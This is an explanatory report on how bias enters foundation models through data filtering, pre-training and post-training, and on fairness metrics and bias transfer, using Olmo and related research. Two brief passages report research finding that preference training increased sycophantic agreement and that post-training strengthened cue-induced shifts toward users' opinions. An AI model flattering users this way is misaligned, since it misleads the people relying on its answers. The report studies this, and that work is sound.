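# Bias risk across uses of AI and its origins in foundation model training

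## What bias in an AI system means and how foundation models are built

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system describes or treats groups of people, such as women and men, speakers of different dialects, or older and younger patients. All systems make mistakes, but a biased system's mistakes or favours affect one group more than another.

Many AI systems are now built on foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and other organisations then adapt to many uses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes models that produce images and video under the term, but the most relevant kind here is the large language model ("language model" for short), which reads and produces text. When a bank's credit score and a hospital's triage tool came from separate projects with separate data,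 a fault in one did not affect the other. Now both can use the same language model, so a fault in that model can affect both.

An engineering team, a city and a social services department might all use the same language model. The engineers use it to suggest code, and the city runs a chatbot on it that answers residents' questions about schools, rubbish collection and benefits. The social services department uses it to condense long case files into a page that a caseworker reads before deciding how much home care someone gets, a use that researchers have tested on English care records. Suppose the model describes a woman's health problems in milder words than a man's identical problems. This flaw will almost never appear in the code suggestions, and some chatbot users will read a slightly slanted sentence. In the care department, it can lead to a woman who cannot wash alone getting several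 hours less help a week. Because the effects differ so much between uses, a bias score for the model alone is a poor guide to the risk. Judging the risk requires knowing where such a flaw comes from and what steps lie between the model's output and its effect on a person.

### From web pages to a working system

The organisation that develops a model is its provider, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. The provider's work is called upstream, and anything that happens in a particular use is called downstream. A deployer can seldom see the upstream choices, let alone change them. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful exception because the institute released the training data and the intermediate versions of the models. The accompanying report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the training stages in order and the size of each.

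Building a foundation model starts with collecting text, mostly from the web, and deciding what to discard. Olmo 3's developers had a pool of about nine trillion cleaned tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion. That is too much for people to read, so developers use automated filters. A filter scores each document for language, toxicity or "quality", and the provider sets the cutoff for removing documents. That cutoff can favour a group. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer who wants only English text keeps the pages that a language-identification tool confidently labels as English. The tool is less accurate at recognising minority varieties of English, so the developer loses those pages and the model works worse for people who write that way.

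Real filters behave much like this. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters over equal numbers of web texts in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. The researchers also estimated African American Language's share of documents in 12 open training corpora. It was 0.18% in a lightly filtered corpus, 0.007% in another, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational pages.

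Even these shares may be too high. They come from a classifier built on Twitter posts. When three native speakers checked a sample from one corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had flagged, and in only 23% of those it had flagged with the highest confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators thought 51% of the texts that did show the features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts, so a model trained on such a corpus learns about the group partly from imitations of its language.

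Filters are not all biased in the same direction, and their effects are hard to predict. Two of the three that broke the pattern in this experiment used Wikipedia as their reference for good writing, though most people would not expect such filters to tolerate dialect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering strategies, found that filters based on document similarity affected mentions of men most, and that quality filters left most of the toxic text in place. A provider can therefore reduce a group's presence in the data without removing the abuse. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Few websites hold transcripts of ordinary Black speech, so even a more tolerant filter would have little of it to keep.

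The next step is pre-training, the first and largest training stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. The model learns associations between gender and occupation from how often words appear together in the text, without anyone writing a rule about women or engineers. Yang and colleagues report that in one English–German corpus, the masculine *der Ingenieur* was 75 times as common as the feminine form, so a translation tool may well use the masculine for any engineer.

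At this stage, the provider decides how much weight to give each source, since it can repeat some texts and sample others lightly. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes selecting data, which limits what the model can know, from reweighting it, which determines what the model emphasises within those limits. A provider that repeats encyclopaedias but uses discussion forums only once gives extra influence to the sort of people who write encyclopaedias. After its main run, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then in a shorter run that included long documents. This process produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. For the larger Olmo 3 model, these stages took about 47 days out of a total of 56.

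The remaining nine went to post-training, which makes the model follow instructions and preferences. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 come from a collection of chat logs, 186,000 are Python programming tasks, and only 7,000 come from a set called OpenAssistant. Someone has to decide whose requests to include and whose idea of a good answer to use. If the sample answers about careers all reflect one country's professional class, the model can pick up that class's assumptions. Bias could plausibly enter this way, but a breakdown of the examples by dataset and skill cannot show that it affected any group.

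The next stage is preference training, in which the model receives pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and the training shifts it towards the better one. The choice of who or what marks the answers could favour a group. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the marking followed a rule of thumb that preferred a larger model's answer to one from a much smaller model in the same family. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, preference training more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that flatters the user. This result concerns flattery, not race or gender, but it shows that a trait can enter at this stage even when the examples have nothing to do with it. A habit of describing one group more warmly could in principle enter the same way. Olmo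 3's post-training ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, many of which a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

The deployer then adapts the finished model by training it further on task data (fine-tuning) or giving it written instructions (prompting). Even a prompt that looks harmless can introduce bias. For example, "summarise this file in 200 words, main needs first" leaves the model to choose which needs are the main ones, and the word limit forces it to omit the others. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on ten years of past decisions passes any bias in those decisions on to the model.

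### Bias in the model and bias in the result

Intrinsic bias is a group association that researchers measure in the model itself, apart from any use. A simple version compares how probable a word is next to terms for one group and next to terms for another. Yang and colleagues give the score as

bias(word) = log [ P(word | group A) / P(word | group B) ]

which is zero when the word goes equally with both. If "nurse" is four times as probable beside "she" as beside "he", the score is the logarithm of four.

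Extrinsic bias is a difference between groups in the model's results on an actual task, such as the share of women's and men's CVs that pass a screen. Under the survey's general condition of fairness, the average of some score *S* over the model's outputs should be the same for inputs that concern group A and inputs that concern group B. What this condition requires depends on *S*. It requires equal selection rates if *S* measures whether an applicant passes, but if *S* measures how positive a description is, a model could meet the condition while rejecting every woman who applies. Yang and colleagues say that other definitions can be reasonable.

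A low intrinsic bias score does not guarantee fair results downstream. Bias transfer occurs when a model's intrinsic bias carries over into the task it is adapted for, and experiments are needed to determine how much carries over.

The harm also comes in two kinds. Representational harm lies in how a group is described or left out, as when a text ties Muslims to terrorism or writes "woman doctor" as if doctors were men by default. Allocational harm lies in how jobs, care, money or other goods are distributed. The same sentence can cause either kind, depending on where it is used. "She copes cheerfully on her own" is a cliché in a chatbot's short story, but in a case file it is a reason to cut the woman's hours of care.

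### Measuring a gap

Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of the men who apply for a job and 45% of the women. The gap in selection rates is 15 percentage points. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

That ratio has a legal meaning in the United States. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) allows exceptions to this "four-fifths rule". A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If 20 men and 20 women apply, for example, the 15-point gap above is a difference of three people.

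People who use the four-fifths rule tend to forget its caveats. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that many computer scientists trying to build fair models refer to the ratio as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to fixed thresholds in general because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates, which matters a great deal for public services. If a tool accepts 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio is 0.98 and the tool passes easily, although it refuses people in the second group three times as often.

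According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guideline, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. The statute behind the guideline, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, would still let applicants sue over a selection procedure that has a disparate impact, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 would remain at legal risk.

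Unlike selection rates, error rates account for who was suitable. Ferrara gives the standard names for the two corresponding fairness criteria. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates across groups, while *equalized odds* requires that suitable people have the same chance of selection in every group, and likewise for unsuitable people. In most real settings a tool cannot satisfy both, even though each sounds fair.

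Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 45 of the women are suitable. A perfect tool picks exactly those 105 people. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but its selection rates are 60% for men and 45% for women. To raise the women's rate to 60%, the employer must also take 15 of the 55 unsuitable women, which means wrongly selecting 27% of unsuitable women and none of the unsuitable men. To lower the men's rate to 45%, the employer must turn away 15 of the 60 suitable men.

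The conflict does not depend on the tool being perfect. Let *t* be the chance that a suitable person passes, *f* the chance that an unsuitable person passes, and *q* the share of a group that is suitable. The group's selection rate is *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

(*t* − *f*)(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

This is zero only if the groups are equally suitable or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool cannot tell suitable people from unsuitable ones and is useless. The remaining question is whether *q* reflects real suitability, which no formula can settle. If "suitable" means "earned good ratings from past managers", and those managers marked women down, then the 45 is itself a product of bias, and equal error rates preserve that bias. If the label is sound, forcing equal selection rates means turning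 away suitable people or accepting unsuitable ones.

A counterfactual test avoids part of this difficulty. The tester gives the system two inputs that differ only in a group attribute, such as the same case file with "Mr" changed to "Mrs" and the pronouns changed to match, and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know who was suitable, because any consistent difference comes from the attribute. Language models often vary their wording from one run to the next, so the tester needs many pairs and repeated runs before calling a difference consistent. A system can pass this test and still treat women worse in practice, because real groups also differ in ways the test doesn't change, such as dialect, schools, career breaks and how doctors write up their pain.

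### What makes risk vary between uses

How serious a gap is depends on the size of the disparity, the harm to each person affected, and the number of people exposed. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate. The table does this for the three uses described at the start, with a gap of two percentage points in every row. All the figures are invented.

| Use | Exposed each year, from the disadvantaged group | Extra bad outcomes at a two-point gap | Cost of each |
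|---|---|---|---|
| Code assistant | 10,000 requests | 200 | Half a minute to ask again |
| Public information chatbot | 1,000,000 questions | 20,000 | A vaguer answer, occasionally a missed deadline |
| Summary read before care is allocated | 50,000 people | 1,000 | No home care |

The code assistant wastes a trivial 100 minutes a year across the whole team, but the same gap in the care department leaves a thousand people without help. If the department approves care for 60% of men and 58% of women with the same needs, the ratio is 0.97, so a deployer that checked only the four-fifths threshold would see no problem. The chatbot is hard to rank because it causes twenty times as many small harms as the care summary causes grave ones, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Representational harm often affects each reader only slightly but reaches a vast number of readers.

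This calculation should use the disparity in outcomes. A large gap in the summary's wording does not affect the outcome if the caseworker ignores the summary, but even a small gap may decide borderline cases if the caseworker relies on it heavily.

Human review and appeals can both reduce the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that caseworkers who open the full file catch half of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, and that one in five of the remaining 500 people appeals and wins. That leaves 400. Both shares could easily be much lower. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out, and a two-point gap shows up only when somebody compares thousands of cases. Reviewers also have their own biases. To appeal, a person has to know that something went wrong and have the energy to contest it, and people who need help washing are less likely to have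 that energy. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, ranks uses by bias risk and requires both human approval and a route of appeal at its highest level, but it gives no figures for how many errors either one catches.

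## When stereotypes enter a language model during training

To remove a stereotype from a language model, a provider needs to know which training stage introduced it. Fixing a stereotype introduced in post-training is fairly cheap because that stage is comparatively short, but one introduced in pre-training may require the provider to start again. Researchers can't identify the stage from the finished model alone. However, some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and researchers can run the same bias test on each copy.

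In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced bias across more than 780 checkpoints. Most came from Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and from Pythia, an older family of open research models. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (weights). Stereotypes appeared very early in pre-training and post-training barely changed them, so the researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. The finding is well supported for the kind of bias they measured, but their experiments don't fully support the conclusion about debiasing.

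### Sentence pairs

The researchers measured intrinsic bias with two public test sets, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. One pair is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each sentence, rather than asking it questions.

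Suppose, with invented figures, that after "full of" the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 and "diligent" a probability of 0.001, and that every other word is equally probable in both sentences. The stereotyped sentence is then four times as probable as the other. On a logarithmic scale the difference is log 4, or 1.39, which comes to 0.14 per token if each sentence has ten tokens. The average over all pairs is the log-probability difference, or LPD:

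LPD = average of [log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(other sentence)]

where each log P is the average per token. A positive LPD means that the model leans towards stereotypes, and its size shows how strongly.

The main bias score is a cruder measure, the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, by however little. A score of 50% isn't quite neutral, because here the researchers divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes (roughly, letters) instead of tokens, which can favour the longer sentence. If the "lazy" sentence has a log-probability of −30, it gets −30/45, or −0.67 per byte. The "diligent" sentence has −31.4 but is four letters longer, so it gets −31.4/49, or −0.64, which is higher. The model is then counted as favouring the "diligent" sentence even though it gives the "lazy" one four times the probability.

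This quirk probably explains why Olmo 2 1B, the version with one billion parameters, does not start at 50%. Before training, its weights are random and all tokens are about equally probable, so the result for most pairs depends on length. The untrained model scores 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs overall and only 20.7% on the pairs about religion. By the end of pre-training, the religion score is 43.2%, which would look like a mild lean against stereotypes without the untrained score for comparison. The change in a score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

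### The first 7% of pre-training

| Point in the training of Olmo 2 1B | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of the way through pre-training | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of the way through | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training, a shorter run on selected data | 59.8% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise comes in the first 0.5% of pre-training, and almost nine-tenths in the first 7%. The larger Olmo 2 models and Pythia 1B also acquired their stereotypes early.

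Over the same period, the models also learned to handle language in general. Yahia and colleagues tracked this with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and found a correlation of 0.90 between LAMBADA performance and the CrowS-Pairs score across the pre-training checkpoints. This correlation is weak evidence of a link, since any two curves that climb steeply and then flatten will correlate.

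Their comparison with the training text is better evidence. For each pair they counted how often the group word and the describing word appear within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own corpus. They turned the counts into pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so twice as often. Subtracting the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy" shows which trait the corpus associates more strongly with Italy. The researchers then tested whether the model favours the same trait, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. The untrained models showed no relationship between the corpus's associations and their own. From step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive and statistically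 significant in both Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both test sets, and in Olmo 2 it persisted through post-training.

A model seems to learn the stereotype that Italians are lazy in much the same way as it learns to associate Italy with pasta. The evidence is still only a correlation, and a count of neighbouring words doesn't capture meaning, so a page arguing that Italians are not lazy also adds to the count.

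The overall score stayed flat after pre-training, but scores for individual categories changed. From the end of mid-training to the finished Olmo 2 1B, the score fell from 60.0% to 56.3% for race and from 48.4% to 40.9% for sexual orientation. It rose from 53.2% to 57.9% for nationality and from 62.2% to 65.6% for gender. Some of this is noise, as the drop for sexual orientation amounts to seven of only 93 pairs. But a provider that tracked only the overall score would have missed all of these changes.

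### Seeds, corpora and filters

Part of what a model learns depends on its random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order in which it sees the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their seed. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and StereoSet scores varied about as little. However, the scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

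CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so that 19-point gap amounts to 14 pairs. The ten models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If the models had settled each pair with a coin weighted 57 to 43, it would have been 5.8. The gap therefore reflects the small size of the test more than how prejudiced each model is. A provider also cannot get rid of bias by picking the seed that scores best, because the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the rankings shifted during training.

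The choice of training text is more deliberate. DataDecide is a set of models trained on different data recipes with everything else held fixed. The researchers tested 25 of them, each with about a billion parameters, and all 25 scored above 50% on both test sets. Changing the training data had effects that were hard to predict. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. A model trained on a blend of 75% one corpus and 25% another scored higher on StereoSet than models trained on either corpus alone.

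Quality filters were no more consistent. One of them, the DCLM classifier, ranks documents by quality, and the developer keeps the top 10%. The table shows the effect of this filter on two corpora, and the effect of a much stricter filter for educational content.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, no extra filter | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |
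| DCLM-Baseline, no extra filter | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% for educational content | 52.00% | 59.97% |

The same filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on the other, while the StereoSet score rose on both. The exact figures are uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points and each recipe was run with only one seed. If seeds matter as much here as in the smaller Pythia models, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 1.7 points, nearly as much as the 1.85-point drop. Providers cannot assume that a filter is safe and have to measure its effect on their own corpus.

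Only the strict educational filter clearly worked. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by more than seven points, well outside the margin of error, but the StereoSet score by only two, which could be chance. Deas and colleagues also found hardly any African American Language in a corpus that keeps only educational pages, so a provider using such a filter could end up with a model that repeats fewer stereotypes about a group but understands that group's own writing less well.

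### Activation patching

A steady score does not prove that post-training leaves the underlying mechanism alone, because a different mechanism could produce the same score. To look inside the models, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a set of numbers, the activation, for every token. The experiment has three runs for each sentence:

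1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word for the group ("Italy"), so that the model can no longer read it properly. The LPD falls.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and see how much of the LPD returns.

The share that returns is

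(LPD patched − LPD corrupted) / (LPD clean − LPD corrupted)

A value of 1 means this one activation restores the whole effect, and 0 means it restores nothing. For gender in Olmo 2 1B before post-training, the clean LPD was 0.241. Adding noise lowered it by 0.096, to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered 70% of the loss and brought the LPD to about 0.21.

The researchers then patched saved activations from the model before post-training into the post-trained one, and did the reverse. The transferred activations worked as well as the model's own, whereas they should have worked badly if post-training had rebuilt the mechanism. At the first layer the recovered share differed by at most 0.024, and the patterns over the later layers were similar. This held for gender, race and profession in Olmo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

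Post-training did not reliably weaken the stereotypes either. In Olmo 2, the LPD for gender rose from 0.241 to 0.261. The LPD for profession rose 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell 9% in Llama 3.2, though that fall is within the margin of error.

This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves these associations in place, but it is less surprising given that post-training barely changed the weights. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction, Olmo 2's weights before and after post-training scored 0.995. The first layer is also an easy test to pass, because an activation that close to the input still mostly reflects which word was there.

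A bigger worry is that the LPD may measure more than stereotypes. Scrambling the group word left 60% of the gender LPD in Olmo 2, even though the model then had little information about which group the sentence described. Perhaps the noise left traces of the word, or perhaps part of the score reflects word frequency rather than the group, for example because "lazy" is more common than "diligent".

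### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped post-training data between models to study cognitive biases, which are irrational habits of judgement that mostly do not concern social groups. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it recommends a treatment with a 90% survival rate but not one with a 10% mortality rate.

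The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained models, Olmo 7B and T5 11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that had been used for the models' existing fine-tuned versions. They trained each combination three times with different seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If instruction data causes the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias profiles. If pre-training causes them, models with the same base should have similar profiles regardless of the instruction data.

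The base model had a stronger influence than the instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is a loose fit, so the base model is far from the only influence.

The design also tilts the result somewhat towards pre-training. Olmo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pre-training data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned. This answers the objection about LoRA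 and weakens the one about architecture, since those two models are much closer in design than Olmo and T5.

Their figures also show why it can be misleading to say that a bias "comes from pre-training". One of the 32 is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 after, while Olmo went from 0.04 to −0.32. The base model seems to determine the direction of the bias, but the bias hardly showed until post-training brought it out, so a provider that tested only the base model would have missed it.

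Some biases may come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines answers that shift because of a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. The internal signal behind these shifts was three to five times as strong after post-training as in the base model, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. The paper also notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. Its base model therefore does not cleanly show what a model is like before post-training.

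### Who the model imagines in a job

Sentence pairs show which wording a model finds probable. Researchers who let models write freely have found that post-training changes a good deal.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gendered words that appear with 220 occupations in Dolma, the training corpus of the first Olmo 7B, and in the model's writing. In Dolma, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then collected over three million short texts from the base model and two post-trained versions, using prompts that did not mention gender, and counted the texts with only male or only female words.

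The stereotype score measures how far occupations are, on average, from an even gender split. It was 0.25 in the corpus, equivalent to a typical occupation being 75% one gender. In the base model it was 0.35, or 85%, so the model's stereotypes were stronger than those in its training text. The score fell to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning and was 0.25 after preference training.

The average improved, but the bias grew in some occupations. Between the base model and the final version, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.18 in computing and mathematics, but rose from 0.04 to 0.33 in cleaning and from 0.02 to 0.37 in healthcare support. The final model wrote more women into most occupations. This brought the jobs that the base model had given mostly to men closer to an even split. It also almost certainly made most cleaners and care assistants women, whereas the base model had split them about evenly.

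In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar shift in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They had the base model and the versions from three successive post-training stages write 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations. In half of the stories, the prompt left the person's gender open. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If a base model made 40% of its characters women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 68%.

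Even so, the ranking of jobs remained, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. Compared with US employment figures, the model overstated the share of women in every occupation except the most male-dominated ones.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones in the fine-tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in that data are male, which should have shifted the model in the opposite direction. So a provider cannot predict the result by counting words in its examples. Post-training also affected stories about men and women differently when the prompt stated the person's gender. Stories about men became much more varied at every stage, while stories about women became slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning and showed no significant gain after the later stages.

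In both experiments, the researchers gave the base model an unfinished text to continue, but gave the post-trained versions a question or a request. Some of the jump after the base model may therefore come from the different prompts. The further rise in Olmo 3, from 2.31 to 3.14, does not have this problem, but the two margins of error overlap.

These results are compatible with what Yahia and colleagues found. Post-training can make a model write about women more often in every job without changing which jobs it associates with women. Whether the overall frequency or the association matters depends on the use. A publisher of school stories would care about both, but neither directly measures how a model will rank the CVs of actual women and men.

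### Does debiasing have to happen in pre-training?

The evidence for this comes mainly from sentence preferences, which can move in the opposite direction from a model's answers. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* by compressing finished models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and a deployer can do it without further training.

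When Marcuzzi and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to three bits per weight, it looked less biased on one test and more biased on another. Its score on RedditBias, which uses pairs of sentences, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people, a janitor or a scientist, failed classes at school, when the text does not say. The right answer is that nobody can tell. On a scale where 100 would be a complete lean towards the stereotype, the model's score rose from 3.8 to 13.0. They explain that compression made the model less certain about all sentences, which narrowed the gap between stereotyped sentences and others while its answers got worse.

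Three-bit compression also seriously damaged the model's general knowledge, so few deployers would use it. A common four-bit method barely changed the model's knowledge or its RedditBias score, but still nearly doubled its BBQ score, to 7.0. Qwen2.5 14B's BBQ score hardly changed, so a deployer can't assume one model's result applies to another.

Compressing a model can change which of its answers are biased even when its overall bias score stays about the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 compressed models with their originals. On some tests, up to 21% of the answers flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Within the same model, bias could get 18.6% worse for one group and 14.1% better for another. Most of the flips occurred where the original model's uncertainty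 was high.

Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ on their checkpoints, but it failed because the early checkpoints often could not produce a valid answer. The two smaller Olmo 2 models also kept choosing the same letter whatever the question, even after post-training. The stereotyped answer is equally often A, B or C, so such a model gets a bias score near zero. The researchers' account therefore covers when bias appears in the probabilities a model assigns, and leaves open when it starts to affect decisions.

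Model size is another limit. The researchers lacked the computing power to test models above 13 billion parameters, and the patching experiment stopped at 1.5 billion. The commercial models behind many public services and hiring tools are far larger and go through much heavier post-training. The early rise in stereotypes probably holds for them too, since they also learn from which words occur together, but it is much less safe to assume that their post-training changes as little.

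Most importantly, none of these experiments tested post-training designed to remove stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues studied models that had been through ordinary post-training, so they cannot say that a targeted version would fail. Their evidence that changing pre-training would work better is also thin. Across 25 recipes, the lowest StereoSet score was 59.35%, and only the strict educational filter brought CrowS-Pairs close to 50%. None of those recipes was designed to reduce bias. A recipe designed for that purpose might do better, but finding one would mean training many models from scratch. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using very small models to make such experiments cheaper.

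It seems sensible for providers to measure stereotypes from the first days of pre-training, when they can still change the data, and to keep working on post-training too. A deployer can run a counterfactual test on its own task, and should test the exact compressed version it plans to use.

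## Whether a model's biases carry over to the tasks it is adapted for

The bias transfer hypothesis is that the stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on the tasks people adapt it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also describe a weaker version, in which the pre-trained model determines most, but not necessarily all, of the downstream harm.

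If a model's biases carry over to the tasks it is adapted for, a provider that removes a stereotype from the model protects everyone who deploys it. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether biases carry over, largely because they adapted their models in different ways. Fine-tuning on plenty of task data tends to override the original model's biases, while prompting mostly leaves them in place.

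### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on one dataset while reducing its bias, then fine-tuned it on a different dataset without bias reduction and checked whether the earlier reduction lasted.

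One task was detecting hate speech. Detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", because the word "Muslim" appears in so many hateful posts. In the first round, on posts from the social network Gab, the researchers penalised the model whenever deleting a word that names a group changed its prediction. The second round used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias score in the table adds up how far the false-alarm rate for each group word differs from the overall rate, so a lower score is better.

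| Training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 11.5 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 8.3 |
| Gab with bias reduction, then Stormfront | 6.9 |
| Stormfront only, with bias reduction | 3.8 |

The debiased model was less biased on its new task, as the hypothesis predicts. But 3.2 points of the 4.6-point improvement came from the extra hate speech training, and the other 1.4 points are smaller than the spread between training runs. Reducing bias directly on the Stormfront data worked much better.

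Upstream debiasing did better on detecting toxic comments, where it raised the share of tweets in African American Language that the detector didn't flag from 78.8% to 81.2%. Debiasing on the task itself lowered that share to 77.5%. On a third task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, the model was slightly more biased after two rounds than after one, even with debiasing. Ferrara cited this work in 2026 as showing that upstream debiasing reduces bias transfer, but the effect is modest and doesn't appear on every task.

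Steed and colleagues also used RoBERTa, but changed the model itself before fine-tuning. Their first task was to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with pronouns removed. They measured intrinsic bias by how strongly the model linked "she" or "he" to each of 28 occupations. For extrinsic bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly labelled the biographies of women and men in the same occupation.

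They tried three changes to the model: applying a standard debiasing method to its representations of words, adding random noise to those representations, and replacing all its weights with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pre-training. Debiasing lowered the intrinsic bias as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even the model without pre-training had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the normal one, with a correlation of 0.93. It must have learned that pattern from the biographies, since it was trained on nothing else.

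Intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a correlation of 0.43 in the ordinary model. But nurses are mostly women in both web text and the biographies, so a model could pick up the same stereotype from either. In a regression meant to separate the two sources, a 10% rise in women's share of the biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A cut in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

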